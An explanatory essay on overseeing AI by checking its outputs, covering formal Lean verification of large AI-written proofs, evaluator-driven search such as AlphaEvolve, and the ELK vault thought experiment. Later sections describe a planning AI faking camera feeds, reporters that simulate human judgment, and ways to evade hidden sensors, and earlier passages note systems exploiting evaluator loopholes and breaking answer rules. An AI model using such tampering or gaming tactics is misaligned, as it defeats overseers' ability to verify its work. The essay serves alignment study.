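# When checking an AI system's outputs is enough: formal results and outcomes seen through sensors

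## What does it mean to oversee an AI system by checking its outputs?

Output-based oversight means judging an AI system by checking what it produces, without relying on its reasoning or its reports about itself. A teacher does the same when they check a pupil's sum by redoing it rather than by asking the pupil, "Are you sure?"

People can also oversee an AI system by reading the working that many models write out before they answer, by questioning the model, or by examining the activity inside its neural network, the large web of adjustable numbers that does the computing. The first two methods depend on the model being candid. The third depends on understanding the network's activity, which researchers can do only partly. Checking the output avoids both difficulties when it works. It works very well for some tasks, such as writing a long mathematical proof, and badly for others, such as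 guarding a diamond in a vault.

### A proof too long to read and a diamond on a screen

Suppose a mathematician asks an AI system to prove a conjecture and receives a file of several million lines. The file is in Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as a programming language and proof assistant for precise definitions, statements and proofs. In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, so a computer program can check each step, though no person is going to. Something like this has already happened with the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude runs to 17 million lines. It came without a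 paper, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

The mathematician wants to know whether the conjecture is true, but sees only the statement of the theorem, an unreadable file, and a program's verdict on that file. The system has, or had while it was working, much more information, including how the argument fits together, which steps matter most, and which other routes failed. The mathematician may still lack this information after the verdict. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a full set of machine checks passed the day after the release. A day later, Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which also drew on AI help, had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

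*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system in charge of the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and whose machinery works in ways too complicated for the diamond's owner to follow. The owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there, but sees only a camera picture of a diamond on a pedestal. The system chooses its actions by predicting their consequences, and it may have worked out something the picture leaves out, such as that the object on the pedestal is a fake or that the camera no longer shows the room.

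In both cases the overseer knows less than the system does, and the mathematician is, if anything, further behind. The vault's owner lacks only one fact, and it is a simple one. As Christiano and colleagues remark, people understand well enough what it means for a camera not to show what is really happening. Yet the mathematician can accept the proof without asking the system anything, while an owner who asks nothing can only hope that the picture is right. So the size of the gap in knowledge can't be what determines whether checking outputs is enough.

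### Checkers, specifications and evaluators

A *checker* is a fixed procedure that accepts or rejects an output. For example, a program that confirms that each row, column and box of a finished sudoku holds every digit once is a checker. Lean's checker is the kernel, a small part of the software. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof has to pass the kernel before anyone treats it as good. Because the procedure is fixed, a checker applies the same rules to every author, and the author's explanations or reassurances don't affect the verdict.

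The checker tests each output against the *specification*, the exact statement of what an output must satisfy. For a sudoku, that means the rules plus the digits already printed in the puzzle. If the specification left out the printed digits, the solution to a different sudoku would pass.

Specifications in mathematics can go wrong in much the same way. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if *n* is 3 or more, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Someone might well write this in Lean as a claim about the "natural numbers", but in Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well formed, even though it is false and isn't Fermat's theorem. This mistake would soon be noticed, because the kernel would reject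 any attempted proof. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove than intended would be harder to notice.

The easier kind of slip happens in practice. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to find exact formulas for numbers that mathematicians can compute only approximately. Their rules forbid answers that just recompute the number, for example by numerical integration. One configuration of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol returned 50 answers that matched the correct number but broke the rules. Checking only the number would have passed all 50, so Wang and colleagues also needed to check the method.

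A checker has *soundness* if it never accepts a false claim. The property runs one way only: a checker that turned down everything would be perfectly sound, and no use to anyone. For a positive example, Lean now ships with an extra kernel called con-leche that comes with a mathematical proof of its own reliability. As de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains, whatever con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory already contains one. (The guarantee covers the checking procedure. De Moura, who created Lean, is careful to add that the software used to build and run con-leche might still have bugs.)

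Many useful checks are not sound. Wang and colleagues' test for formulas accepts a candidate if it agrees with the reference value to 20 decimal places, or to fewer if fewer have been verified. A wrong formula that matched for 20 places and differed at the 21st would pass. Such a coincidence is unlikely, so a match is strong evidence, but Wang and colleagues still call a matching formula a conjecture until somebody proves it.

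An *evaluator* is a person, a program or a mixture of the two that gives feedback on the system's work. The vault's owner, who looks at the screen in the morning and marks the night's work "good", is an evaluator. The term is broader than "checker" because an evaluator may have no fixed rules and may well approve of things that are false.

### What the model knows and does not report

*Latent knowledge* is information about the world that a model represents but does not report, and that the evaluator cannot observe. In the vault, it might be the fact that the camera no longer shows the room.

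Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a more everyday example of a system that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check an answer about rainfall against the measurements, but they can't check an answer about whether the sun was shining, because no instrument measured sunshine. The system may still be able to infer this fairly well, since sunshine affects the other readings.

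Friedl and colleagues make explicit that "latent" means latent *for the person asking*, which earlier discussions had left vague. A fact can therefore be latent even when the system has no data that the person lacks. In their example, a drone streams its camera picture and laser-scanner readings to a human operator, so both have exactly the same data. The laser readings are a cloud of points that the operator can't interpret, but the drone can turn them into shapes and distances. A latent fact can also become observable later. Astronomers first inferred the planet Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle then saw it through a telescope in September 1846.

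Friedl and colleagues concede that no theory of knowledge is generally accepted. They avoid having to settle whether a model really "knows" anything by treating a system's beliefs as a model of what causes what in its surroundings. Experiments also give some support to the idea that a model can hold an answer it does not give. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could still pick out the correct answers, and the best of them were more accurate, on average, than the models' own replies. The models were small and their quirk was artificial, so the result shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how common it is.

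*Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows, including what the evaluator cannot check. If someone solved it for the vault, the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and learn what the system actually believes. Mallen and Belrose use the name slightly differently, to mean finding patterns inside the network that track the truth even when the model's reply is false.

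Checking and eliciting succeed under different conditions, although both seem to end with the overseer learning something true. A check succeeds when the verdict on the output is right, whatever the system believed. A program that filled in sudoku grids at random and happened on a correct one would pass without knowing anything about the answer. Elicitation succeeds when the report matches the system's belief, even if the belief is wrong. For example, the weather system might honestly report its best guess that the sun was out on a day when it wasn't. So someone who relies on a check has to trust the checker and the specification, while someone who relies on elicitation has to trust the system's honesty and competence.

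A successful check removes the need to ask the system whether its result is right. But after the Lean kernel confirms that a theorem follows from the axioms, a mathematician may still want to know *why* it is true. Getting the system to explain this in a form a person can follow is a separate task.

### Results that no person knew

For most of the history of computing, this distinction made little practical difference, because people usually had their own idea of what the right answer looked like. That has changed, in large part because systems now search for answers that score well on automatic checks. In the template that *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes, a language model proposes a piece of code, an automatic evaluator scores it, and a loop keeps the best candidates and tries to improve them. FunSearch introduced this template and used it to find new cap sets, which are large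 collections of points in a grid-like space with no three in a line. Nobody had to know the answer in advance, because the search only required a way to score candidates.

Wang and colleagues say such problems have a generator-verifier gap, meaning that answers are hard to produce and easy to check. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, consists of 113 such problems, most of them unsolved when they compiled it. One asks for three 10-by-10 grids, each filled with ten symbols so that no symbol repeats in any row or column. When any two of the grids are overlaid, each of the 100 possible pairs of symbols must appear exactly once. Wang and colleagues list the existence of three such grids as an open question, but if a model printed them, anyone could check them by hand in an afternoon. No model they tested solved that problem, but GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol between them found six answers to other problems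 that either settle open questions or beat the best published result, and specialists have verified all six.

Other systems produce a proof along with the discovery. *At the Limits of Computability* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a system that studies Turing machines, which are very simple idealized computers. Some of them run for so long that nobody can follow them step by step. The system looked for compact rules that sum up many steps of a machine's run. It found new rules for eleven machines and proved them in Lean.

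Checking outputs is also harder when there are many of them. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) put the number of problems given to the model at about 4,000. Mathematicians cannot referee 722 research papers nearly as fast as a model writes them. Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, by Xena's count, and OpenAI has since retracted three of the others because of a sign error. Lean code does not always settle a paper's result, because for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI never claimed that it did.

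If a check settles whether a result is right, the overseer doesn't need to ask the system what it knows. This is a strong reason to rely on such checks where possible, because it is hard to make the system's answers reliable. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if every piece of feedback during training is correct.

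But most of what people want from AI systems is something other than theorems or diamonds, such as drugs that lower blood pressure without harming the liver, or software that keeps intruders out. In each case, somebody has to decide whether checking the output is enough, or whether the judgment still depends on information the system has but hasn't reported.

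## Why is checking enough for a proof or an algorithm?

Suppose someone announces that the 21-digit number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, and offers two factors as evidence:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

A person searching for those factors by hand could divide by each prime in turn, but would fail more than ten million times before reaching the smaller one. Any prime factor of this number must be one more than a multiple of 134, but that still leaves about 1.4 million candidates. Checking the answer takes one long multiplication, which fits on a sheet of paper. The result is the same whoever supplied the factors, even if they guessed or lied about everything else.

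The multiplication settles only the claim that these two numbers have that product. It doesn't show that the two factors are themselves prime. (They are, but that takes a separate check.)

### Certificates

The pair of factors is a *certificate*, which is information that lets someone confirm a claim without repeating the work of finding it. A filled-in grid is a certificate that a sudoku has a solution. In two of the three kinds of problem in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the object itself is the certificate, because a program can test directly whether it has the required properties or beats the published record.

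A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the statement is right, it only matters that a proof exists, not what it contains. In practice, however, Langley adds that people who maintain verified software have to keep repairing its proofs as the code changes, and that a complicated enough proof can use up the proof checker's memory.

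Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work to write. Langley cites seL4, a project that proved the core of an operating system correct, where the engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the software. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its AI had written in 11 days. The Kepler and Fermat projects both translated a known argument, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

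AI has made formal proofs take much less work to produce, and checking them was already quick. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines, and the con-leche checker verifies all of it in about 100 seconds, according to de Moura.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof in a journal is an incomplete certificate, because it leaves out steps that the author considers obvious and the referee has to fill them in. A proof assistant such as Lean requires every step and verifies the proof by type checking, which many compilers also use to check programs.

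In most programming languages, each value has a *type*, or kind, such as whole number or text. The computer can then reject a program that divides a number by text. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it, called a *proof term*, is a value of that type.

A proof term for the statement "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true" is a small function that takes a pair, a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the same two proofs in the opposite order. If the function didn't swap them, it would return a proof of "A and B", which has the wrong type, and Lean would reject it. The documentation of Rocq, an older proof assistant with a closely related logic, describes the kernel as a type checker, which confirms that each term has the type it is supposed to have.

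Mathematicians usually found their subject on sets, and might wonder whether they lose anything by switching to types. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate standard set theory into a type theory of this kind and back again. (The return trip needs some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets.)

Hardly anyone writes long proof terms directly. People instead use *tactics*, commands such as "simplify this" or "finish this by linear arithmetic" that each build part of the term. Some tactics are elaborate programs and may well have bugs. But the kernel checks the resulting term and rejects it if it is invalid, so a faulty tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system, as The Lean Language Reference explains.

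Lean's kernel checks an AI system's proof the same way it checks a tactic's. The system may be far more complicated than a tactic, and nobody may know how it arrived at its argument, but it still has to produce a term that the kernel accepts.

This is why Lean's designers keep the kernel small. Its main jobs are to work out the type of an expression, simplify expressions by computing them, and decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. *What is the kernel?* quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on the principle behind this, the de Bruijn criterion. If a proof assistant produces its proofs in a small core language, people can ignore bugs in the proof search and rely only on the program that checks the result.

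People don't have to rely on Lean's own kernel, either. Lean can export a proof as a data file, which a separate program can read and check. *What is the kernel?* says that writing such a checker takes more than an afternoon but is within reach of a dedicated amateur. According to Breitner, a public collection now lists 36 of them. The hope is that a bug in one will not be in the others. Having several checkers became more important in 2026, when AI models turned out to be very good at finding bugs in the kernel and in other checkers.

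### One day of checks on the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on November 20, 2026, severely tested all of this machinery. Its 17 million lines fill 175,187 files, which Lean calls modules. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge explained releasing only code by saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

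The people who checked the proof used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on Xena eight days earlier, for anyone faced with a claim that a proof "is checked in Lean". The Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all four on November 21. Many of the details come from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), a running log that Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept on the day of the release.

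**Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?** The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. As Maier explains, the hypothesis is that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. Mathlib states this in two lines of code: if zeta is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted this definition, which belongs to Mathlib rather than to Alpöge's code, so this can't be a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

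Other theorems are much less convenient to check. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. A paper in OpenAI's October release claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

**Does the code compile?** Compiling a Lean file runs its tactics and sends the resulting proofs to the kernel, so code that fails to compile proves nothing. Compiling a very large proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. According to Sutherland's log, all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof had compiled without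 an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. Dozens of other people compiled it and got the same exported file.

A proof can compile in Lean and still have a gap, because Lean lets authors write "sorry" where a proof should go and add their own axioms. Both show up when someone asks Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms, which include the axiom of choice.

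**Does it prove the right statement?** A file could contain a theorem called `riemannHypothesis` that says something easier, for instance because the author changed what a symbol means. So the community wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and a tool called Comparator matched it against Alpöge's theorem. According to Reservoir, Lean's package registry, Comparator builds and exports both files inside a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer) and checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both. A second, independently written tool gave the same result. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, so nobody had altered the library.

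**Is the proof itself valid?** Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, so a hostile author could interfere with the check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones, and lists "unaligned AI" among the situations that call for the strictest procedure. The final checks therefore ran on an exported data file of about 62 gigabytes, which contains no executable code. The table combines Sutherland's results with the next day's joint statement.

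| Checker | Where it comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Ships with Lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules one by one, and later the exported file |
| nanoda | Written independently, in Rust | Accepted the exported file in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro's checker, written in Lean | Accepted every module; five needed a higher limit on the number of steps |
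| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a proof of its own reliability | Accepted about 1.47 million declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-ron | A translation of con-leche into Rust | An older version could not read one definition and gave no verdict; the joint statement lists con-ron among the checkers used |

Each row rules out a slightly different kind of fault. A programming slip in the official kernel is unlikely to recur in nanoda, because its developers wrote it separately. Con-leche's own proof rules out such slips, leaving only faults in the software that builds and runs it. De Moura explains that Breitner had con-leche translated into Rust because the same fault is very unlikely to exist in Rust's tools as well.

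Nobody had to take Claude's word for the result, even though Claude was heavily involved. Claude had found the proof and written con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But con-leche's own proof had passed the official kernel, and nanoda has no reported connection with Claude. Sutherland also published the exported file with its digital fingerprint, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can run the check again, using a checker they wrote themselves if they like.

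According to Torres's summary of *Quanta Magazine*'s account, the search took months of expert-guided work with Claude. The fastest check took a few minutes at most.

### Searching against an automatic evaluator

A proof is only one kind of certificate. Mathematicians often want an object, such as an efficient packing or a graph with many edges and no triangles, and a short program can measure how good a candidate is. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, searches for such objects. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*.

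In AlphaEvolve, as in FunSearch, a language model repeatedly rewrites the programs that have scored best so far. The user supplies a few simple starting programs and the evaluator, which is a fixed piece of code.

In what Georgiev and colleagues call *search mode*, each program searches for the object instead of describing it directly, and has a fixed time (say, 100 seconds) to improve on the best one so far. One slow, compute-heavy call to the language model can thus lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. The programs may be nearly impossible to read, but this doesn't affect the result, because the evaluator scores the object that the program produces.

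One of the 67 problems concerns curves that never go below zero, sit on an interval of length 1/2, and have an area of 1 under them. If you flip such a curve left to right and slide the flipped copy across the original, each position of the copy gives a total, which is the sum of the products of the two heights. The problem is to find how small the largest of these totals can be. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians knew that the answer was between 1.28 and 1.50992. Any curve whose largest total is below 1.50992 lowers the upper bound, and a calculation is enough to confirm it. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published bound using a cheap language model, for a few dollars.

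Finding a better curve cannot improve the *lower* figure, because that figure is a claim about every possible curve. Georgiev and colleagues therefore describe AlphaEvolve as a tool for finding examples, not for proving limits that hold for all of them. Across the 67 problems, it matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most, but the evaluator had to be free of loopholes because AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited them.

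### From a good score to a general claim

If an algorithm sorts one list of names, anyone can look down the list and see that it is in order. But no number of successful tests proves that the algorithm will sort *every* list.

Georgiev and colleagues ran into this with AlphaEvolve's *generalizer mode*, in which the system has to write one program that solves a problem at every size. They used it on Kakeya sets in a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime number. A line that leaves the grid through one face re-enters through the opposite one. A Kakeya set is a collection of grid points that contains a complete line in every possible direction, and the problem is to use as few points as possible.

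The evaluator ran each of AlphaEvolve's programs on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the sets, scaled to the size of the grid. This gives solid information about those primes, but mathematicians wanted a result for infinitely many primes. Georgiev and colleagues therefore passed the most promising programs to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, and asked it to find a formula for the size of the set and prove it.

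In three dimensions this went smoothly. For every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4, one of the constructions gives a Kakeya set with at most

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points. For *p* = 13 that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. Georgiev and colleagues could compare such formulas with the sizes they had already computed, which gave them some confidence in Deep Think's reasoning. To be certain in one case, they had another system, AlphaProof, turn the argument into a formal Lean proof. It could do so only because the argument, though long, used fairly elementary steps that Mathlib already covered.

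The method failed in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a much more advanced topic, and AlphaProof couldn't formalize it. There was also no exact formula for the size, only an estimate with an error term, so Georgiev and colleagues had nothing precise to compare with their computed sizes. They checked the proof by hand, and did the same in five dimensions.

The three results therefore rest on different kinds of support, although they came out of the same process. For the formalized three-dimensional construction, a reader has to trust Lean and the statement. For the other two, a reader has to trust that very good mathematicians didn't overlook a mistake. Mathematics has nearly always worked this way, and the hand-checked results are probably right. But experts had to spend time checking each proof by hand, and a faster AI system would not have shortened that work.

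### What a passed check leaves unsaid

A passed check does not provide understanding, and this was already true when people wrote the formal proofs. In *Verified Collaboration*, de Moura (2025) recounts how the mathematician Peter Scholze asked in 2020 for a formal check of a theorem that had nearly driven him crazy. Johan Commelin's team finished in 2022 without fully understanding the whole argument. Commelin said he could see only about two steps ahead, with Lean as a guide. Scholze, at least, had written the original proof. On the day the Riemann hypothesis result was released, *Quanta* expected that mathematicians would accept it before anyone understood it, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that extracting the ideas would take years.

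The check also doesn't show that a result matters. Lean's kernel accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, just as it would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets are a less extreme example. They match the two largest terms of the previous best bound and improve only the smaller ones, which the earlier work had not been trying to optimize. People who know the field have to judge whether that improvement matters.

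A check also covers only what the system hands over. If the system provides no proof, the statement may be false, it may be true but very hard to prove, or the system may have found a proof and withheld it. The checker can't distinguish these cases. Showing that no proof or no better construction exists requires a separate proof, which a checker can also verify.

A second experiment by Georgiev and colleagues shows that an unimpressive result can reveal little about what an AI system is able to find. They asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a two-dimensional grid of *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime. (In a Nikodym set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set.) Without hints, the best sets it found left out only some multiple of *q* log *q* points. They then ran it again and mentioned that a set could leave out about *q*^1.5 points,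 which is far more for large *q*, but didn't say how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets, and eventually reached the size they had mentioned.

Nothing suggests that AlphaEvolve deliberately underperformed in the first run. The evaluator scored every set correctly in both runs, but the first run's scores didn't show that the same system could do so much better.

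## Why does checking fail when the outcome is seen through sensors?

When AlphaEvolve returns a set of grid points, the evaluator scores those points directly. The owner of the SmartVault scores a video of the diamond instead of the diamond itself, and the system they are judging also operates the building where the camera hangs.

### How the vault chooses a plan

Christiano and colleagues build their imaginary system from ordinary parts. A neural network called the *predictor* takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People watch some of these forecasts and rate how good they look, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then runs many action sequences through the predictor, and the vault carries out the one whose forecast the second model rates highest.

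People judge the forecasts because they can't follow most of the actions, but anyone can see whether a picture shows a diamond.

Suppose a robber is on the way and the search has found two plans. In the first, a trapdoor opens under the robber, and the predictor gives a 95% chance that the camera will still show a diamond an hour later. In the second, a mechanical arm holds a photograph of the room in front of the camera while the robber leaves with the diamond. Photographs are reliable, so the predictor gives a 99% chance that the camera will show a diamond under this plan, and the search picks it.

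The search compares scores that don't depend on where the diamond is, so it can choose a deceptive plan without any intent to deceive. If faking the picture is easier, or slightly more reliable, than guarding the diamond, that is enough for the search to choose it. A weak search might never find a trick that a careful viewer would miss. A stronger search tries more plans and finds more ways to guard the diamond, but also more ways to fake the picture, so improving the system doesn't remove the problem.

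More attentive viewers would catch a photograph with a visible edge and give that plan a low mark. But the search would then select from honest plans and the tricks those viewers still miss, such as swapping the diamond for a convincing fake.

The owner could also refuse to use a system that picks plans nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues take this option seriously, but worry that such systems will be so effective that somebody will deploy one anyway.

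### Asking the predictor

The predictor seems to contain the missing fact, because it must somehow take the photograph into account to forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the robber leaves. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a second output to the network, the *reporter*, which reuses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no" for a plan whose forecast shows a diamond, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

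People can only teach the reporter answers that they know. In the simplest training strategy, a weak AI runs the vault so that people can follow everything that happens, including some blatant attempts to tamper with the camera. People label these cases and train the reporter to match the labels, hoping that it will keep answering truthfully about plans that nobody can follow.

Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal representation into human terms. For instance, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and picks the description that covers it. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and the forecast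 video alone, and gives that as its answer.

Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trapdoor catches the robber | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber carries the diamond out in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The arm holds up a crooked photograph | A diamond, with the photograph's edge showing | No | No |
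| The arm holds up a perfect photograph | A diamond | No | Yes |

Only the last case separates the two reporters, and people can't label it correctly, because they would be fooled too.

Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on the labeled cases, and neither reporter makes any. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would settle on the direct translator, since the predictor has already done the work of understanding the situation. They just can't show that it would. The labels are human judgments, after all, so imitating human judgment is in a sense the exact rule behind the data. And if people mislabel a few cases, the human simulator copies their mistakes and gets the better score. (Friedl and colleagues have since proved versions of both points, as part of their impossibility result.)

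A reporter that is a human simulator doesn't help the owner. It answers "yes" about exactly those plans that would have fooled the owner anyway, so the search keeps choosing them.

### Sensors that don't count toward the score

If more sensors are added and their readings count toward the score, the search will look for plans that look good on all of them. Bad plans that do so are harder to find, which helps, but they may still exist. A cleverer approach is to keep some of the sensors out of the score.

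Wentworth (2022), in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, makes the best case for this. In Wentworth's setup the predictor learns to forecast every sensor, but the search sees only some of them. It picks the plan *A* that maximizes

E[ *u*(later readings) | do(*A*), earlier readings ]

Here *u* is the score, E is the average over what the predictor expects, and do(*A*) means that the vault carries out the plan. All the readings in this formula come from the scored sensors. Say the scored sensor is a camera and the hidden one is a scale under the pedestal. A plan that fakes only the camera's picture gets the same score as a plan that fakes both readings, so nothing in the score steers the search toward faking both. If faking the scale uses up anything that could have made the camera trick more reliable, the search will choose the plan that fakes only the camera. The owner can then compare the forecasts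 for the two sensors before the vault does anything. If the camera is forecast to show a diamond and the scale is forecast to read zero, something is wrong.

I think this argument is correct within its limits. A search leads to tampering with whatever its score depends on, but not with anything else unless that takes no extra effort.

A trick that fools the scored cameras sometimes fools the hidden ones too, as commenters on Wentworth's post pointed out. A screen across the middle of the room fools both the scored camera and the hidden one next to it, though nobody chose the screen for that reason. Adding scored cameras makes this more likely. With one camera, the easiest trick is to hold a photograph up to the lens, but with a grid of them it may be to use a counterfeit diamond, which fools every camera, including the hidden ones. The hidden sensors should therefore measure something quite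 different from the scored ones.

A hidden sensor also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose it detects the vault planning to tamper, and the developers change the design and try again until the alarm stays quiet. They have then selected a design that doesn't set off the alarm, whether or not it is honest. One commenter called the method a one-time-use recipe for finding out that you have failed, and Wentworth agreed. Another thought this too strict, because the evidence weakens with each attempt rather than vanishing, and developers could keep further layers of sensors in reserve. Nobody in the exchange could say how quickly the evidence weakens.

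Wentworth also concedes that the argument covers only tampering by the vault's own search. A thief has their own reasons to fool every sensor. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief doesn't know about, comparing the fake with earlier footage will reveal the swap. Wentworth has no solution for a thief who knows the diamond perfectly, but expects that one exists.

### Can hidden sensors stay hidden?

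Christiano's objection is to a different use of hidden sensors. Some people had proposed showing the extra readings to the people who label the reporter's training data, so that they would make fewer mistakes. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano replies that training might then produce a better human simulator, one that forecasts *all* the sensors and reports what a person would conclude from the complete set. (The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, is the institute where Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote their report.)

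Such a simulator would need information about the hidden sensors, but Christiano thinks getting it could take little computation. The AI might notice the sensors, or guess where they are from what it has learned about the developers' past behavior. Even if it were unsure, it could predict what a sensor would read and assume that a person will see the result.

Defenders of the idea answered that developers control what the system learns from. If all of its data predates the new sensors, and the developers leave out records of their own past actions, it is hard to see how the system could plan around those sensors. This seems right for a narrow system trained only on data from inside a vault, but it is much less convincing for a system trained on a large part of what people have written. Such a system will almost certainly learn that people build microphones and scales, and it could assume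 as a precaution that the owner has some.

The two sides are partly arguing about different proposals. Wentworth considers it pretty hopeless to train an honest reporter with hidden sensors. Because Wentworth's version doesn't train a reporter, a cleverer human simulator is no threat to it. Knowledge of the hidden sensors isn't much of a threat either, unless the score depends on them, even indirectly, for example because the people who assign the score have seen what the hidden sensors recorded on earlier nights.

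Other proposals would have the AI predict what an imaginary sensor would show at any location the owner chooses. The training data could come only from real sensors. If the model has information that a sensor doesn't exist, it might treat a question about that sensor as an odd entry someone typed into the dataset, and base its prediction on that. Some tampering might also defeat every possible sensor. Christiano imagines tiny machines that have replaced everything in the room with replicas. If you cracked an egg to test them, they would make the right sound and produce a yolk.

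The owner might instead ask a second AI to design an experiment that would expose any tampering. An experiment can also *create* evidence of tampering where there was none, though, so the owner would have to look at how much work it takes. A short experiment that turns up something suspicious suggests that the tampering was already there. But suppose, as Christiano does, that an AI which spends 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering leaves behind a trick that takes *N* steps to undo. Exposing a 200-step trick takes 10 steps, which is short enough to count as evidence. Exposing a 3,100-step trick takes 300 steps, which is more than it would take to tamper with an untouched vault from scratch, so the heavily tampered vault would look safer than the untouched one.

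Christiano claims that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. I don't find the tiny machines very worrying in practice. The accidental screen and the worn-out alarm worry me more, since neither requires an especially capable AI.

A later ARC post, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, is more favorable to sensors. The owner could install many redundant ones, pay people to attack them, and get help from other AI systems. The owner wouldn't need a sensor that is always accurate, only enough evidence to decide whether a set of recordings *might* result from tampering, and could reject anything doubtful. The post remarks that a human rebellion that left no trace would be almost unthinkable today.

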